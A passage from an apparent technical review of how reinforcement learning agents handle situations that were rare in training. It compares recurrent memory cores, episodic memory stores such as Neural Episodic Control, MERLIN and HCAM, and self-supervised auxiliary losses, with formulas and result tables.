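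The Gridworld results do not fit the simple version of the account. Even on an unfamiliar map, an agent could find its target by searching room by room and remembering where it has been. None of the agents seems to have learned to do this, since all of them score far lower on rare pairs. This is probably because common maps supply most of the training experience, and on those maps a memorised route earns the reward sooner than a search does. A within-episode memory therefore helps only if the episode contains the needed information and training has rewarded the agent for looking for it and using it.

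More recent work also suggests that holding on to information is seldom the hard part. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, left recurrent cores at their random starting weights and trained only the layers around them. They used the GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, and the LRU, a linear recurrent unit with the update

hₜ = Λhₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ

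where Λ makes each entry of the state fade at its own rate. In one test the agent saw a single cue, then a run of blank observations, and had to report the cue at the end. The trained and untrained GRU both succeeded every time with delays of up to 128 steps. The trained LRU managed 512 steps and the untrained one 256. Across 18 settings of POPGym, a collection of memory tasks, the untrained LRU averaged 0.464 and the trained one 0.458, while the untrained GRU reached 89 percent of the trained GRU's score.

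Training the layers that read the memory mattered more. When Wang and colleagues also froze the small mixing layers after each recurrent unit, the LRU agent's average fell from 0.464 to 0.392. If random weights can carry a cue for hundreds of steps, then an agent that fails on a rare object probably does so because its encoder and the layers that use the memory have not learned to interpret what it sees. This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues did not vary how often situations occurred. Untrained cores also failed on several counting tasks in an earlier experiment that the paper cites.

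### Why the example of language models may not carry over

Chan and colleagues tried a transformer because the largest language models can recall some passages that were rare in their training text. When such a passage is absent from the prompt, the model has to produce it from its weights rather than by attending to a record of the past. They therefore hoped that a transformer's weights might learn better from few examples, and that its attention might give the agent a better memory of the episode.

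They suggest several reasons why this did not happen, including scale, the training objective and the kind of experience. Their transformer had four layers, and they thought it would be prohibitively difficult to test one the size of a large language model. A language model's training objective gives it a correct next word to learn from at every position in its text, whereas an agent in the lifting task receives one reward per episode. The encoders also stayed the same whichever core the agent used, so a small 32-unit LSTM still processed the instruction's words.

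Their other reason concerns context. A language model can draw on many consecutive sentences at once, while an IMPALA agent can't draw on anything outside the current episode. Chan and colleagues take this as a reason to study memories that last across episodes, which could store an earlier encounter with a whisk. (Their paragraph on memory ends in mid-sentence, after the words "We also did not find".)

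### What newer comparisons add

Transformers have not become the obvious choice for agents since 2022. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes their impact as more modest in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, and attributes this to their lack of recurrence and to the computation attention requires, which grows with the square of the sequence length. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) compares cores in agents that must take on new tasks without further training. On a simulated walker with unreliable observations, a GRU did better than a transformer and S4, a state-space model that updates its state by a linear rule much like the LRU's. All three had states of the same size. These results agree with Chan and colleagues' finding that the older recurrent design is hard to beat, though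 the 2025 paper notes that transformers and state-space models outperform GRUs in agents that learn a model of their environment.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, August 2026) suggests that no such ranking is fixed. Its experiments trained six cores with and without exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for meeting something new. One bonus, E3B, pays more for observations unlike those from earlier in the same episode. Besides the GRU and LSTM, the cores included RetNet and GatedDeltaNet, which are relatives of the transformer that need less computation, and Mamba-2, a state-space model. In the hidden-path task, the agent must find an invisible path by trial and error, returning to the start after each wrong step. In the distant-cue task, it sees an object and later has to choose the matching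 one at a junction, where guessing succeeds half the time. In the recall task, it sees ten symbols and has to reproduce them in reverse. The table shows average success over ten runs when the task rewards only success.

| Core | Hidden path: no bonus / E3B | Distant cue: no bonus / E3B | Recall: no bonus / E3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 / 0.18 | 0.50 / 0.92 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| LSTM | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.50 / 0.98 | 0.91 / 0.93 |
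| RetNet | 0.16 / 0.56 | 0.49 / 0.91 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 / 0.63 | 0.76 / 0.97 | 0.33 / 0.31 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 / 0.34 | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| Memoryless | 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

On the hidden path, the cores with memory look almost equal until the bonus makes the agents explore, and then GatedDeltaNet outperforms the LSTM by a wide margin. With the distant cue, the bonus mostly raises weak cores to the level of strong ones instead, though Malegaonkar and colleagues warn that how much the gap narrows depends on the scale used to measure it. In the recall task, the agent's actions don't affect which symbols it sees, so exploring can't help, and the GRU and LSTM lead with or without the bonus.

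The comparison also depends on which behavior is rewarded. When Malegaonkar and colleagues rewarded the agent for each step of progress along the hidden path, RetNet scored 0.75 without any bonus and 0.61 with E3B. An equally frequent reward for stepping on squares the agent already knew left every core at 0.07 or below, because the agents settled into collecting that reward. With a small penalty for stepping off the path, the agents stopped exploring and never found the goal, so every core scored zero. Adding either bonus got the stronger cores learning again.

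Chan and colleagues compared their memory cores under one algorithm, with no exploration bonus, so the LSTM's lead over the transformer might not hold under a different training setup. An agent that explored more might learn to search the Gridworld's rooms. But the exploration bonus E3B compares an observation only with others from the same episode, so a rare object should get roughly the same bonus as a common one. No bonus can make the environment present rare objects more often.

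Wang and colleagues, Malegaonkar and colleagues and the zero-shot study all report averages over episodes or tasks, with no separate scores for situations that were rare in training. An average can rise without any improvement on rare cases, as it did for the transformer in the Gridworld, so better results on these benchmarks are weak evidence that an agent handles rare cases better.

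## Can a memory that lasts beyond the episode help?

An external memory that persists across episodes could keep a record of an agent's only encounter with a whisk, whereas a memory core loses that record when the episode ends. Agents with such external memories learn much faster than others at first, but very few experiments have measured how they perform in situations that were rare in training. The case for this remedy therefore rests largely on theory and indirect evidence.

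### The case for keeping single events

The main argument for such a memory comes from neuroscience. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed that the brain has two learning systems because no single system could both learn general patterns and record individual events well. The neocortex changes in small steps over many experiences and so learns what they have in common. Learning a new event in one large step would disturb what the same connections already encode. The hippocampus therefore records individual events quickly and replays them later, so that the cortex can learn from them gradually. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) updated this theory of complementary learning systems. They pointed out that the brain can replay an important event more often than it occurred in the environment.

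Lasting memory is appealing for rare cases because an agent can store a complete record of an event after one encounter, in a single step, however rare the event is. Gradient descent can need hundreds of steps to halve the error on a rare class, as in Kunstner and colleagues' simple model. The event's frequency still determines how long the agent waits for the first encounter and how many entries it collects.

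*Hippocampal Contributions to Control* (Lengyel and Dayan, 2007) compares two ways for an agent to choose actions: planning with a learned model of its environment, and repeating a sequence of actions that once worked. The model predicts the next state and the reward for each action. When the agent has little data, these predictions are poor, and the errors accumulate as it plans further ahead. Repeating a successful sequence avoids this problem. In the simple environments analysed, stored episodes were most useful at the very start of learning, before the agent had enough data for a good model. Even after a million episodes, an agent may still have too little data about a rare case to be past this stage. However, repeating old actions works only if they lead to the same results again, and *Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks* (2018) describes this line of work as intended for nearly deterministic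 environments.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a statistical reason to memorise individual cases. He considers a classifier whose data come from many subpopulations, some so rare that they appear only once in training. The learner can't tell whether such an example is noise or the only training example of a subpopulation that will appear again. If the data have a long tail, many of these examples do come from subpopulations that will appear again, so a learner that doesn't fit them loses accuracy. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common subpopulations and 1,000 training examples. About 368 subpopulations will appear exactly once, and they will make up about 37 percent of future cases. A learner that dismissed every one-off example as noise would have to guess on all of these cases.

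A large network can memorise examples in its weights, so Feldman's result does not require an external store. The result also concerns average accuracy, which gives little reason to memorise extremely rare cases. The rare pairs of map and goal in Chan and colleagues' Gridworld come up so seldom that remembering them would hardly change the training score. They are worth remembering only if each situation counts for more than its frequency.

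### How episodic control works

In episodic control, an agent chooses actions by looking up how similar situations turned out before. *Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) combines this idea with a deep network. Its agent keeps a separate store for each action. Each entry pairs a key, the encoder's vector for a past observation, with a value, an estimate of the discounted reward that followed that action.

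To make a decision, the agent encodes its current observation as a vector h and finds the 50 nearest keys in each store. Its estimate for an action is a weighted average of the values attached to those keys:

Q = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

wᵢ = k(h, hᵢ) / Σⱼ k(h, hⱼ)

k(h, hᵢ) = 1 / (‖h − hᵢ‖² + δ)

hᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of entry i, and δ = 0.001 keeps the weight finite when a key matches exactly. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally picks one at random to explore.

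Suppose the agent is at a junction and the store for "turn left" contains three neighbours. Two come from common episodes in which turning left achieved little, and one from a rare episode in which it led to the goal.

| Stored entry | Squared distance from h | k | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare success | 0.049 | 20 | 0.727 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Common episode A | 0.199 | 5 | 0.182 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
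| Common episode B | 0.399 | 2.5 | 0.091 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The estimate for turning left is 0.69. If the store for "turn right" gives 0.30, the agent turns left because of a single past success. By comparison, a network that predicted 0.15 for turning left and then moved one percent of the way towards the new outcome of 0.9 would predict about 0.16.

Averaging over more neighbours smooths out noise in common situations, but it can hide a rare success unless the new observation closely resembles the stored one. If the store returns 50 entries, and the other 49 are common episodes at a squared distance of 0.199 with values of 0.1, the rare success gets only 7.5 percent of the weight. The estimate drops to 0.16, although the rare success is still the nearest entry. An exact match would raise the estimate to 0.74, because k would then be 1,000.

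After each decision, the agent writes a new entry. Its value combines the rewards over the next N steps with the stores' own estimate of what remains:

Q⁽ᴺ⁾ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᴺ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γᴺ maxₐ Q(sₜ₊ₙ, a)

Here N in the subscripts is written as n, and sₜ₊ₙ is the state reached after N steps. Pritzel and colleagues set N to 100, so one success immediately raises the values that the agent stores for up to 100 earlier steps. Ordinary one-step Q-learning passes the same information back a single step at a time. If the exact key is already in the store, the agent moves its value v towards the new estimate instead of adding an entry:

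v ← v + α(Q⁽ᴺ⁾ − v)

The rate α can be large because changing one entry does not overwrite the others. Gradient descent trains the encoder much more slowly, on batches from the latest 100,000 steps, and also slightly adjusts the stored keys and values.

Pritzel and colleagues tested the agent on 57 Atari games, with scores scaled so that a human player gets 100. After 10 million frames its median score was 54.6, compared with 22.4 for an agent that used prioritised replay, which trains more often on surprising past experience. After 40 million frames, or 185 hours of play, the prioritised replay agent led by 89.0 to 83.3. The memory helped the agent learn faster early on but did not give it a higher final score. Model-free episodic control, a simpler method whose keys come from a fixed random projection of the image, reached 45.4 after 10 million frames, so much of the early advantage did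 not depend on a learned encoder.

Pritzel and colleagues attribute slow learning in ordinary agents partly to a problem similar to that of rare cases. When rewards are sparse, unrewarding moments greatly outnumber rewarding ones, which they describe as a form of class imbalance, and a network predicts the large rewards poorly. But they measured performance with Atari scores, which cover a whole game, and did not separate common situations from rare ones.

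### Values, internal states and sequences

A stored value records how well an action worked for the goal that the agent had at the time. If a new instruction names a different object, that value may be no use. Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Been There, Done That*, instead stored the internal state of an LSTM, along with a key that identifies the context. When a similar context returns, an extra gate r lets the stored state back into the network:

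cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ + rₜ ⊙ c_stored

The first two terms are the ordinary LSTM update. The third restores what the agent had worked out on its earlier visit, such as where the objects were, and the rest of the network can use this information for a new goal. But the stored activations may represent something different once the network's weights have changed, while a stored value of 0.9 still means a reward of 0.9.

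An agent can also store descriptions of what it observed. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung et al., 2018) introduced MERLIN, an agent that compresses each observation from about 10,000 numbers to about 100 and stores the result. MERLIN learns this compression mainly by prediction. At every step it predicts the next compressed state from its memory, corrects the prediction using the actual observation, and tries to reconstruct that observation from the corrected state. It also predicts the coming reward, which helps the compressed state retain details that matter for the task. MERLIN later adds to each entry a weighted sum of the states that followed, so the entry for a landmark can also contain information about a goal the agent found afterwards.

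MERLIN's memory covers one episode. Wayne and colleagues tested it on the card game Memory, in which the player turns over cards and has to remember where the matching ones are. MERLIN found an optimal strategy, but an agent with a similar external memory, trained only by reward, could not solve the game. In unfamiliar mazes of up to seven rooms, MERLIN returned to a goal more than twice as often in 90 seconds as the comparison agents. These results suggest that an external memory helps little unless the agent has learned what to store, and that training on reward alone can teach this poorly. This could particularly affect rare cases, which produce few rewards.

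The Hierarchical Chunk Attention Memory (HCAM), which Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards mental time travel*, introduced, stores whole sequences. It divides the past into chunks of fixed length and summarises each chunk by averaging its steps. To recall something, it first scores the summaries S against a query q:

R = softmax(q · S)

It then applies ordinary attention inside the k highest-scoring chunks and adds up the results, weighting each by its score in R. With 100 chunks of 32 steps and k = 4, this takes about 228 comparisons at each step, while full attention would take 3,200.

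In one test, an agent watched up to eight dancers perform in turn and then had to go to the one who had performed a particular dance. HCAM did well even with long delays between dances. A gated transformer did worse, even though the eight-dance version with short delays fit within its attention window. In another test, agents had to remember which box each object was hidden in. With 30-second delays, HCAM succeeded while the transformer performed near chance. HCAM agents also learned the names of three new objects and used them after ten unrelated tasks, although they had trained with at most two such tasks.

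HCAM normally empties its memory between episodes. In one version of the naming test, Lampinen and colleagues left the memory intact, and the agents recalled words from four episodes earlier without having trained to do so. All the HCAM agents also trained to reconstruct their current observations, and they needed this training to succeed.

These results don't show that HCAM or MERLIN would help with rare training cases. In these tests, the information to recall was recent, and the agent had practised the same kind of task many times. Only details such as which dancer did what were new. The agent may have last met a rare case thousands of episodes ago. Lampinen and colleagues say that HCAM can hold tens of thousands of steps on the hardware of the time. If an episode lasts 100 steps, 50,000 steps cover only 500 episodes, while a rare pair in the Gridworld comes up about once in 18,000 episodes.

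### Why rare events are hard to store and retrieve

A memory can only preserve successes the agent has already had. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, Pritzel and colleagues' agent averaged 42 points, less than half the reward for picking up the first key.

If the agent does meet the rare event, it must then keep the record. Neural Episodic Control holds up to 500,000 entries for each action. With four equally used actions, 100-step episodes and a new entry at every step, the stores would fill after about 20,000 episodes. In that time, the agent would meet a rare Gridworld pair about once on average. When a store is full, the agent overwrites the entry that has gone longest without appearing among the neighbours of a query. This rule is likely to work against rare cases, because if the encoder separates a rare situation well from common ones, no common query will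 retrieve its entry, and the agent is then likely to overwrite it. Fernandes and colleagues designed their momentum-boosted memory to keep rare experiences longer.

The agent must also retrieve the record, which requires the encoder to produce similar vectors for the old encounter and the new one. But the encoder has trained mostly on common situations. If it has not learned to tell a whisk from a ladle, the nearest keys when the agent sees a whisk may all belong to ladles.

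Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Episodic Control*, tested how much retrieval depends on the encoder. They took 300 states from text-based navigation tasks, 100 for each of three correct actions, and checked whether a state's nearest neighbours had the same correct action. When a language model described each state and a pretrained text encoder turned the description into a vector, more than 95 percent of the nearest neighbours matched. An encoder trained on the task for 70,000 frames did only slightly better than an untrained one. That encoder was still barely trained, and all of the states came from ordinary play, so the result doesn't show how badly a well-trained encoder retrieves rare cases. But an agent's encoder may remain barely trained on rare objects long after it has learned the common ones.

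Long gaps between encounters make retrieval harder still. As training changes the encoder, an old key becomes less similar to the vector that the same observation would produce now. Pritzel and colleagues rely on the encoder changing slowly, and their agent can also update a key when retrieving it. Rare entries go the longest between retrievals, so their keys have the most time to become outdated.

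Finally, many stores favour high rewards rather than rare events. In one common design, which Yang and colleagues describe, the value for a state and action is the highest return R that the agent has ever obtained from them:

H ← max(H, R)

Keeping only the best result is sensible in a deterministic environment, where the agent can repeat its best attempt, but misleading in a random one. If an action earns a reward of 1 only once in ten tries, the store will show 1 after the first success, even though the action is worth 0.1 on average. The rule also discards the worst outcomes, so an agent that crosses a road safely nine times and has an accident on the tenth would keep only the good result.

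Miao (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Learning From Failures*, calling existing episodic memories "success-centric". The method, for simulated and real robots, stores the final steps before a fall or collision. At each step, the robot samples several possible actions, often five or ten, and picks one that is far from the actions that preceded similar failures and that a trained network rates as low-risk. The simulated robots needed about a third less training on average. Early in training, one humanoid robot stayed up for an average of 829 out of a possible 1,000 steps, compared with 431 without the failure memory.

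This shows that records of low rewards can be useful, but the failures were not rare. Falls dominate the early training of a walking robot, so the memory had plenty of examples. Miao did not test whether the memory could help a competent robot avoid an accident it had experienced only once.

Yang and colleagues describe nearly the opposite problem. When rewards are sparse, they say, a store fills with experiences that earned almost nothing, so retrieval mostly returns these. Both problems can occur in the same store, because the maximum rule keeps the best result for each state and action, but most states may never have led to a reward. In both cases, the store gives an entry no extra weight for coming from a rare situation.

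### What happens when retrieval is easy

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, avoided most of these difficulties by giving agents the right memories. They studied latent learning, the ability to pick up information that is irrelevant to the current task but useful later. In the classic experiments, rats that explored a maze when they were not hungry ignored the food there, but later, when hungry, they went straight to it. The paper proposes a benefit of a fast memory store beyond those described by the theory of complementary learning systems. Learning in the weights tends to tie information to the task the agent was doing at the time, whereas a stored experience can serve a different task later.

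The researchers adapted Chan and colleagues' Gridworld to test this. They created 3,072 mazes with Zipfian frequencies (α = 1), so the most common maze made up about 12 percent of episodes and the rarest appeared about once in 26,000 episodes. Each maze contained 20 objects. The agent trained to find 15 of them and often passed the other five, which were never its target during training. At test time, it had to find one of those five.

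All the agents trained with IMPALA and also learned to reconstruct their images and text. Some also had an "oracle" memory, which supplied stored memory states from at least one relevant earlier episode, along with states from irrelevant episodes. Agents with this memory found the five untrained objects significantly more often than agents without it, though much less often than objects they had trained on. The researchers note that changes in the network since the states were stored probably reduced the benefit.

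An object that is never a target resembles an extremely rare goal, and the agent may have seen it many times while looking for something else. The result therefore suggests that memory could help with rare goals in places the agent knows well. But Lampinen and colleagues tested the untrained objects only in the most frequent mazes, so we do not know how the agent would do in a maze it had visited once. The experiment also does not show that an agent could find the relevant episode by itself, which is probably the harder part when that episode is one among tens of thousands.

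Even with the oracle memory, the agent failed on untrained objects when each training episode had only one target instead of the usual five in a row. With five targets in the same maze, it could use what it saw on the way to the first when looking for the others. The agent apparently had to learn to use recent information within an episode before it could use old information from another.

A language task showed the same pattern. A small transformer was trained on relations such as "X contains Y" and then tested on the reverse, "Y is a subset of X". Without retrieval, it almost always failed on reversals unseen in training. With retrieval, it did very well if some training examples had shown both directions together, but its accuracy was only about 12 percent if none had. Retrieving irrelevant examples did not help, so the benefit came from the content of the memories.

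A long tail of situations can even make a memory more useful. When Lampinen and colleagues trained their agents on 100 mazes instead of 3,072, performance on the untrained objects fell sharply, even with retrieval. With 3,072 mazes, about 40 percent of episodes take place outside the 100 most common mazes, so the agent is often somewhere unfamiliar and benefits from attending to what it has just seen. In Chan and colleagues' original Gridworld, by contrast, the most common map makes up 63 percent of episodes, and an agent can do well by memorising a few routes. The effect of skew may therefore depend on how much of the training lies in the tail, as well as on how rare the rarest cases are.

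### External memory in language-model agents

Agents built on large language models often keep an external memory in text. A pretrained model might make rare events easier to retrieve, since it already has words for objects the agent has rarely seen. In *Agentic Episodic Control*, for example, a language model describes each observation, and the agent stores the description's vector, the best action so far from that state, and the return from that action. During play, the model also judges whether the current moment is critical. If it is, the agent looks up the nearest entry and takes the stored action. Otherwise, the language model chooses the action, using a map of the places the agent has visited.

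The table shows the average success rates that Yang and colleagues report after 70,000 frames of training on five text-based tasks. The baseline is DRRN, a standard reinforcement learning agent for text games. The third column is DRRN with a conventional episodic memory, and the fourth is a language model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning to act directly.

| Task | DRRN | DRRN with episodic memory | Fine-tuned language model | Agentic Episodic Control |
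|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Pick up an object, with distractors | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Pick up an object | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Unlock a door | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Find an object in several rooms | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

A conventional memory added little to DRRN except on the first task. The much larger gains of Agentic Episodic Control can't be credited to memory alone, because a language model with 32 billion parameters also chose many of the actions. When the agent consulted the same memory at every step instead of only at critical moments, it did worse on all three tasks the researchers checked, with the largest drop on unlocking the door.

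Yang and colleagues also tested the agent with target objects that had not appeared in training. Its success rates changed little, from 0.84 to 0.83 on the first task and from 0.23 to 0.20 on the last. This is encouraging, since an agent that can handle new objects might also handle rare ones. Rare objects pose a different problem, though, because the agent may have learned something wrong about them or learned to favour common ones instead. The experiments did not vary how often the agent met each object.

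Song and Cai (2027), in *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents*, do report a separate score for infrequent situations. Their agent moves through a network of up to 1,000 linked states while a language model uses stored transitions to predict the next state. The researchers rank the states by the number of visits and define the tail error as

tail error = wrong predictions in the less-visited half of states / all visits to that half.

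This resembles rare evaluation, except that each state is weighted by its number of visits. In one comparison using this measure, their best method was wrong on 21 percent of all predictions but on 80 percent of those in the less-visited half.

Song and Cai's method ranks the stored memories and gives the memory at rank r a share of the prompt proportional to 1/r^τ, the same form as a Zipfian distribution. It keeps the top memories in detail and condenses the rest into a summary. With τ = 1, its tail error was 0.778, compared with 0.948 for a memory organised as a graph, and its prompts were slightly shorter. Putting the entire history into the prompt gave a tail error of 1.000, although the prompt was more than 20 times as long. That history must have included the records of rarely visited states, but the model did not use them.

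In Song and Cai's comparison at equal prompt length, giving low-ranked memory entries more space made performance on rare states worse. The tail error rose from 0.805 with τ = 1 to 0.861 when every rank had an equal share, and to 0.917 when the order was reversed. One explanation is that the ranking reflects relevance to the present step, so the few records about a rare state could come first when the agent is in that state. But the paper sometimes describes the ranking as one of past use, which would favour common states and make the result harder to explain.

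Retrieval can also introduce its own skew. When a language model made the choices, the most-used tenth of the memories received 44 percent of all accesses. In one type of network, turning retrieval on made access more unequal even when the agent moved at random. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, rose from 0.35 to 0.63.

The tail error is measured on states that were rare within a single run, not in training. The language model's weights stayed fixed, so the experiment tests how well a model uses a few recent records. It does not show whether an external memory can make up for a situation being rare across thousands of training episodes.

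## Why might self-supervised learning be less sensitive to frequency?

An external memory can retrieve a rare experience only if the encoder gives similar vectors to the old encounter and the new one. Training on reward alone may never teach the encoder to do this for an object the agent seldom meets, such as a whisk. A self-supervised loss trains the encoder on every observation, rewarded or not. Research on image recognition suggests that skewed data degrades features learned this way less than features learned from labels. It still degrades them, though, and some popular self-supervised losses contain an assumption that can make the skew more harmful.

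### Three kinds of loss

An agent with an auxiliary loss minimises a weighted sum,

L = L_RL + λL_aux

where L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss and λ sets how much the auxiliary loss counts. Both losses send gradients into the same network.

In reconstruction, an extra network called the decoder predicts the current observation from the agent's internal state. Chan and colleagues use the state hₜ of the memory core. For an image, the loss is

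L_rec = −Σᵢ [oᵢ log ôᵢ + (1 − oᵢ) log(1 − ôᵢ)]

where oᵢ is one of the image's colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ôᵢ is the decoder's prediction of it. The loss is smallest when every prediction is exactly right. For an instruction, the loss adds up −log p over the words, where p is the probability that the decoder gave to the correct word. Predicting an image that the network has just received may sound trivial, but a Playroom image contains 96 × 72 × 3 = 20,736 numbers and the LSTM's output only 512. The network has to find a compact description of what it sees.

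A contrastive loss compares images instead of redrawing them. The training program makes two altered copies, or views, of an image, for instance by cropping it or shifting its colours. The usual form of the loss, InfoNCE, is

L_con = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σₙ exp(sₙ/τ)) ]

Here s₊ is the similarity between the encoder's vectors for the two views, each sₙ is the similarity between the first view and a different image (a "negative"), and τ is a constant called the temperature. The loss is low when the two views resemble each other more than they resemble the other images. Suppose that τ = 0.5, that two views of a whisk have a similarity of 0.8, and that the whisk has a similarity of 0 to a cup and 0.2 to a ladle. The loss is then 0.41. If the encoder fails to distinguish the ladle from the whisk, so that their similarity is also 0.8, the loss rises to 0.79, and training pushes their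 vectors apart.

BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent), which Grill and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs no negatives. One network, with weights θ, processes the first view and predicts the vector that a second network, with weights ξ, gives to the other view:

L_BYOL = ‖p − z′‖² = 2 − 2 p·z′

The prediction p and the target z′ both have length 1, so the loss is zero when they point the same way. Gradient descent changes only θ, and the second network slowly follows the first:

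ξ ← mξ + (1 − m)θ

with m close to 1. An encoder that gave every image the same vector would also have a loss of zero and would be useless. Contrastive losses prevent this collapse by pushing different images apart. BYOL usually avoids it thanks to the prediction step and the slow-moving target, although nothing in the formula rules it out.

### More to learn from each encounter

In the lifting task, the agent receives one reward per episode, but reconstruction supplies 20,736 targets at every step, whatever the agent lifts. An agent that walks past a whisk on its way to a cup learns little about whisks from the reward, but it cannot reconstruct the scene perfectly without representing the whisk's shape and colour.

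Chan and colleagues also point out that many self-supervised methods should, in theory, group similar inputs together somewhat regardless of how often they occur. Some of these methods can be interpreted exactly as clustering. If every view of a whisk were in one cluster, far from the ladles, the agent could learn about all those views from a single reward for lifting a whisk.

### Evidence from image recognition

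The main evidence Chan and colleagues cite is *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance* (Liu, HaoChen and colleagues, 2021). Liu's team trained networks on subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some subsets had equal numbers of images in each class, while in others the most common class was 250 times as frequent as the rarest. One network learned from the labels and another was trained with MoCo v2, a contrastive method. The team then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its features, using the full, balanced ImageNet. The table shows the classifier's percentage accuracy on a balanced test set.

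| Training images | Self-supervised: balanced | Self-supervised: skewed | Supervised: balanced | Supervised: skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 50.4 | 49.5 | 54.3 | 52.9 |
| 87,000 | 43.5 | 43.2 | 51.6 | 49.6 |
| 58,000 | 40.9 | 39.5 | 46.1 | 44.0 |
| 29,000 | 37.0 | 36.6 | 40.5 | 37.3 |
| 14,000 | 30.8 | 30.5 | 26.3 | 24.9 |

Skewed training data lowered scores by 0.3 to 1.4 points for self-supervised features and by 1.4 to 3.2 points for supervised ones. The drop was smaller for self-supervised features in every row, but the difference was small in some rows, and Liu and colleagues give no error margins for this test. In every row but the last, the supervised network trained on skewed data still beat the self-supervised network trained on balanced data. Self-supervised networks did better than supervised ones when the researchers fine-tuned both to recognise birds, cars, aircraft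 and pets. With 116,000 training images, the self-supervised networks' average accuracy was 80.2 percent after skewed training and 80.3 after balanced training, compared with 75.5 and 76.6 for the supervised networks.

These are averages over all classes, so they correspond to uniform evaluation rather than rare evaluation.

### Learning about rare things from common ones

Liu and colleagues' explanation is that self-supervised networks learn richer features from the common classes, and that some of these features also help with rare ones. They prove this for an artificial problem with two common classes and one rare class. Leaving out noise, the inputs are

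common class 1: x = e₁ − qce₂

common class 2: x = −e₁ − qce₂

rare class: x = e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular directions, c is a large constant, and q is 0 or 1 at random. Only e₁ distinguishes the common classes from each other, so a supervised network learns e₁ and largely ignores e₂. The rare class has too few examples to teach it e₂. A self-supervised network learns e₂ from the common classes, because their inputs vary so much in that direction, and can then use it to recognise the rare class.

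They also tested the idea on altered photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. Five common classes had 5,000 images each, with the labelled object on the left and half of a random image on the right. Five rare classes had ten images each, with the left half blank and the labelled object on the right. After training, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to 25,000 images of the rare classes. Its accuracy was 70.1 percent with features from SimCLR, another contrastive method, and 44.3 percent with supervised features. With features learned from the 50 rare images alone, accuracy was 36.5 percent, about the same as with features from an untrained network.

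However, the network may have often seen the kinds of object in the rare classes. The right halves of the common images came from random CIFAR-10 pictures. If those pictures covered all ten categories, about 12,500 of them showed the same kinds of object as the rare classes. In that case, the experiment resembles Lampinen and colleagues' maze, where the agent often passed objects that were never its target. It shows that a network can learn about common but task-irrelevant things through self-supervision, but is weaker evidence that it can learn about things it has hardly ever seen.

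### The auxiliary loss is skewed too

A self-supervised loss is also an average over the training data, so a rare situation again contributes little to each update. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, work out the effect for a small transformer trained with InfoNCE on artificial inputs that mix common and rare features. By the end of training, the strength with which a neuron represents a feature is roughly proportional to

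εⱼ / ε_max

where εⱼ is the frequency of feature j and ε_max that of the commonest feature. A feature that is a hundred times less frequent than the commonest therefore ends up about a hundred times weaker. Imbalance also leaves fewer neurons that specialise in a single feature, so the network must be larger to represent them all.

Self-supervised learning is still sensitive to frequency. Liu and colleagues trained a network with SimSiam, a method that uses no negative examples, on a version of CIFAR-10 in which half the classes had 5,000 images each and half had 50. Its loss was higher on new images than on training images, by 0.081 for rare classes and 0.035 for common ones, a sign that it had overfitted the rare images. Accuracy was 84.3 percent, compared with 85.8 percent with balanced data. Regularising more strongly on images that seemed rare raised it to 85.6 percent.

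A further difficulty is that contrastive losses train the encoder to separate only the images they compare. If a batch contained 256 pictures of single objects at the lifting task's frequencies, at least one of the ten rarest objects would appear in about 2 percent of batches, and two different ones in about one batch in 4,000. If the whisk and the ladle are both among the ten, the encoder gets plenty of training in distinguishing a whisk from a cup but almost none in distinguishing it from a ladle.

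Almpanakis and Kreshuk (2026), in *Dataset-Level Regularization for Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning*, show how to solve part of this problem. Their method periodically encodes the whole dataset, computes a set of well-spread target vectors, and trains each image towards its own target, so an image no longer needs other rare images in its batch. On medical images where the researchers had thinned out some classes, recall on those classes (the share of their images that the classifier recognised) was about ten points higher than with SimCLR. The same researchers' *IConE* (2026), which keeps a trainable vector for every image, also outperformed the methods they compared it with at every level of imbalance. But a target computed from the whole dataset still weights each class in proportion to its number of images. Almpanakis and Kreshuk conclude that their method fixes the poor estimates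 from small batches but not the imbalance itself.

### A small object in a few frames

Reconstruction works pixel by pixel, so a rare object may also lose out by being small. Suppose that a whisk is present in one training episode in 1,000, that the agent can see it during a quarter of that episode, and that it then covers 12 × 12 pixels of the 96 × 72 image. Its share of all the pixels in training is

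1/1,000 × 1/4 × 144/6,912 ≈ 0.0000052

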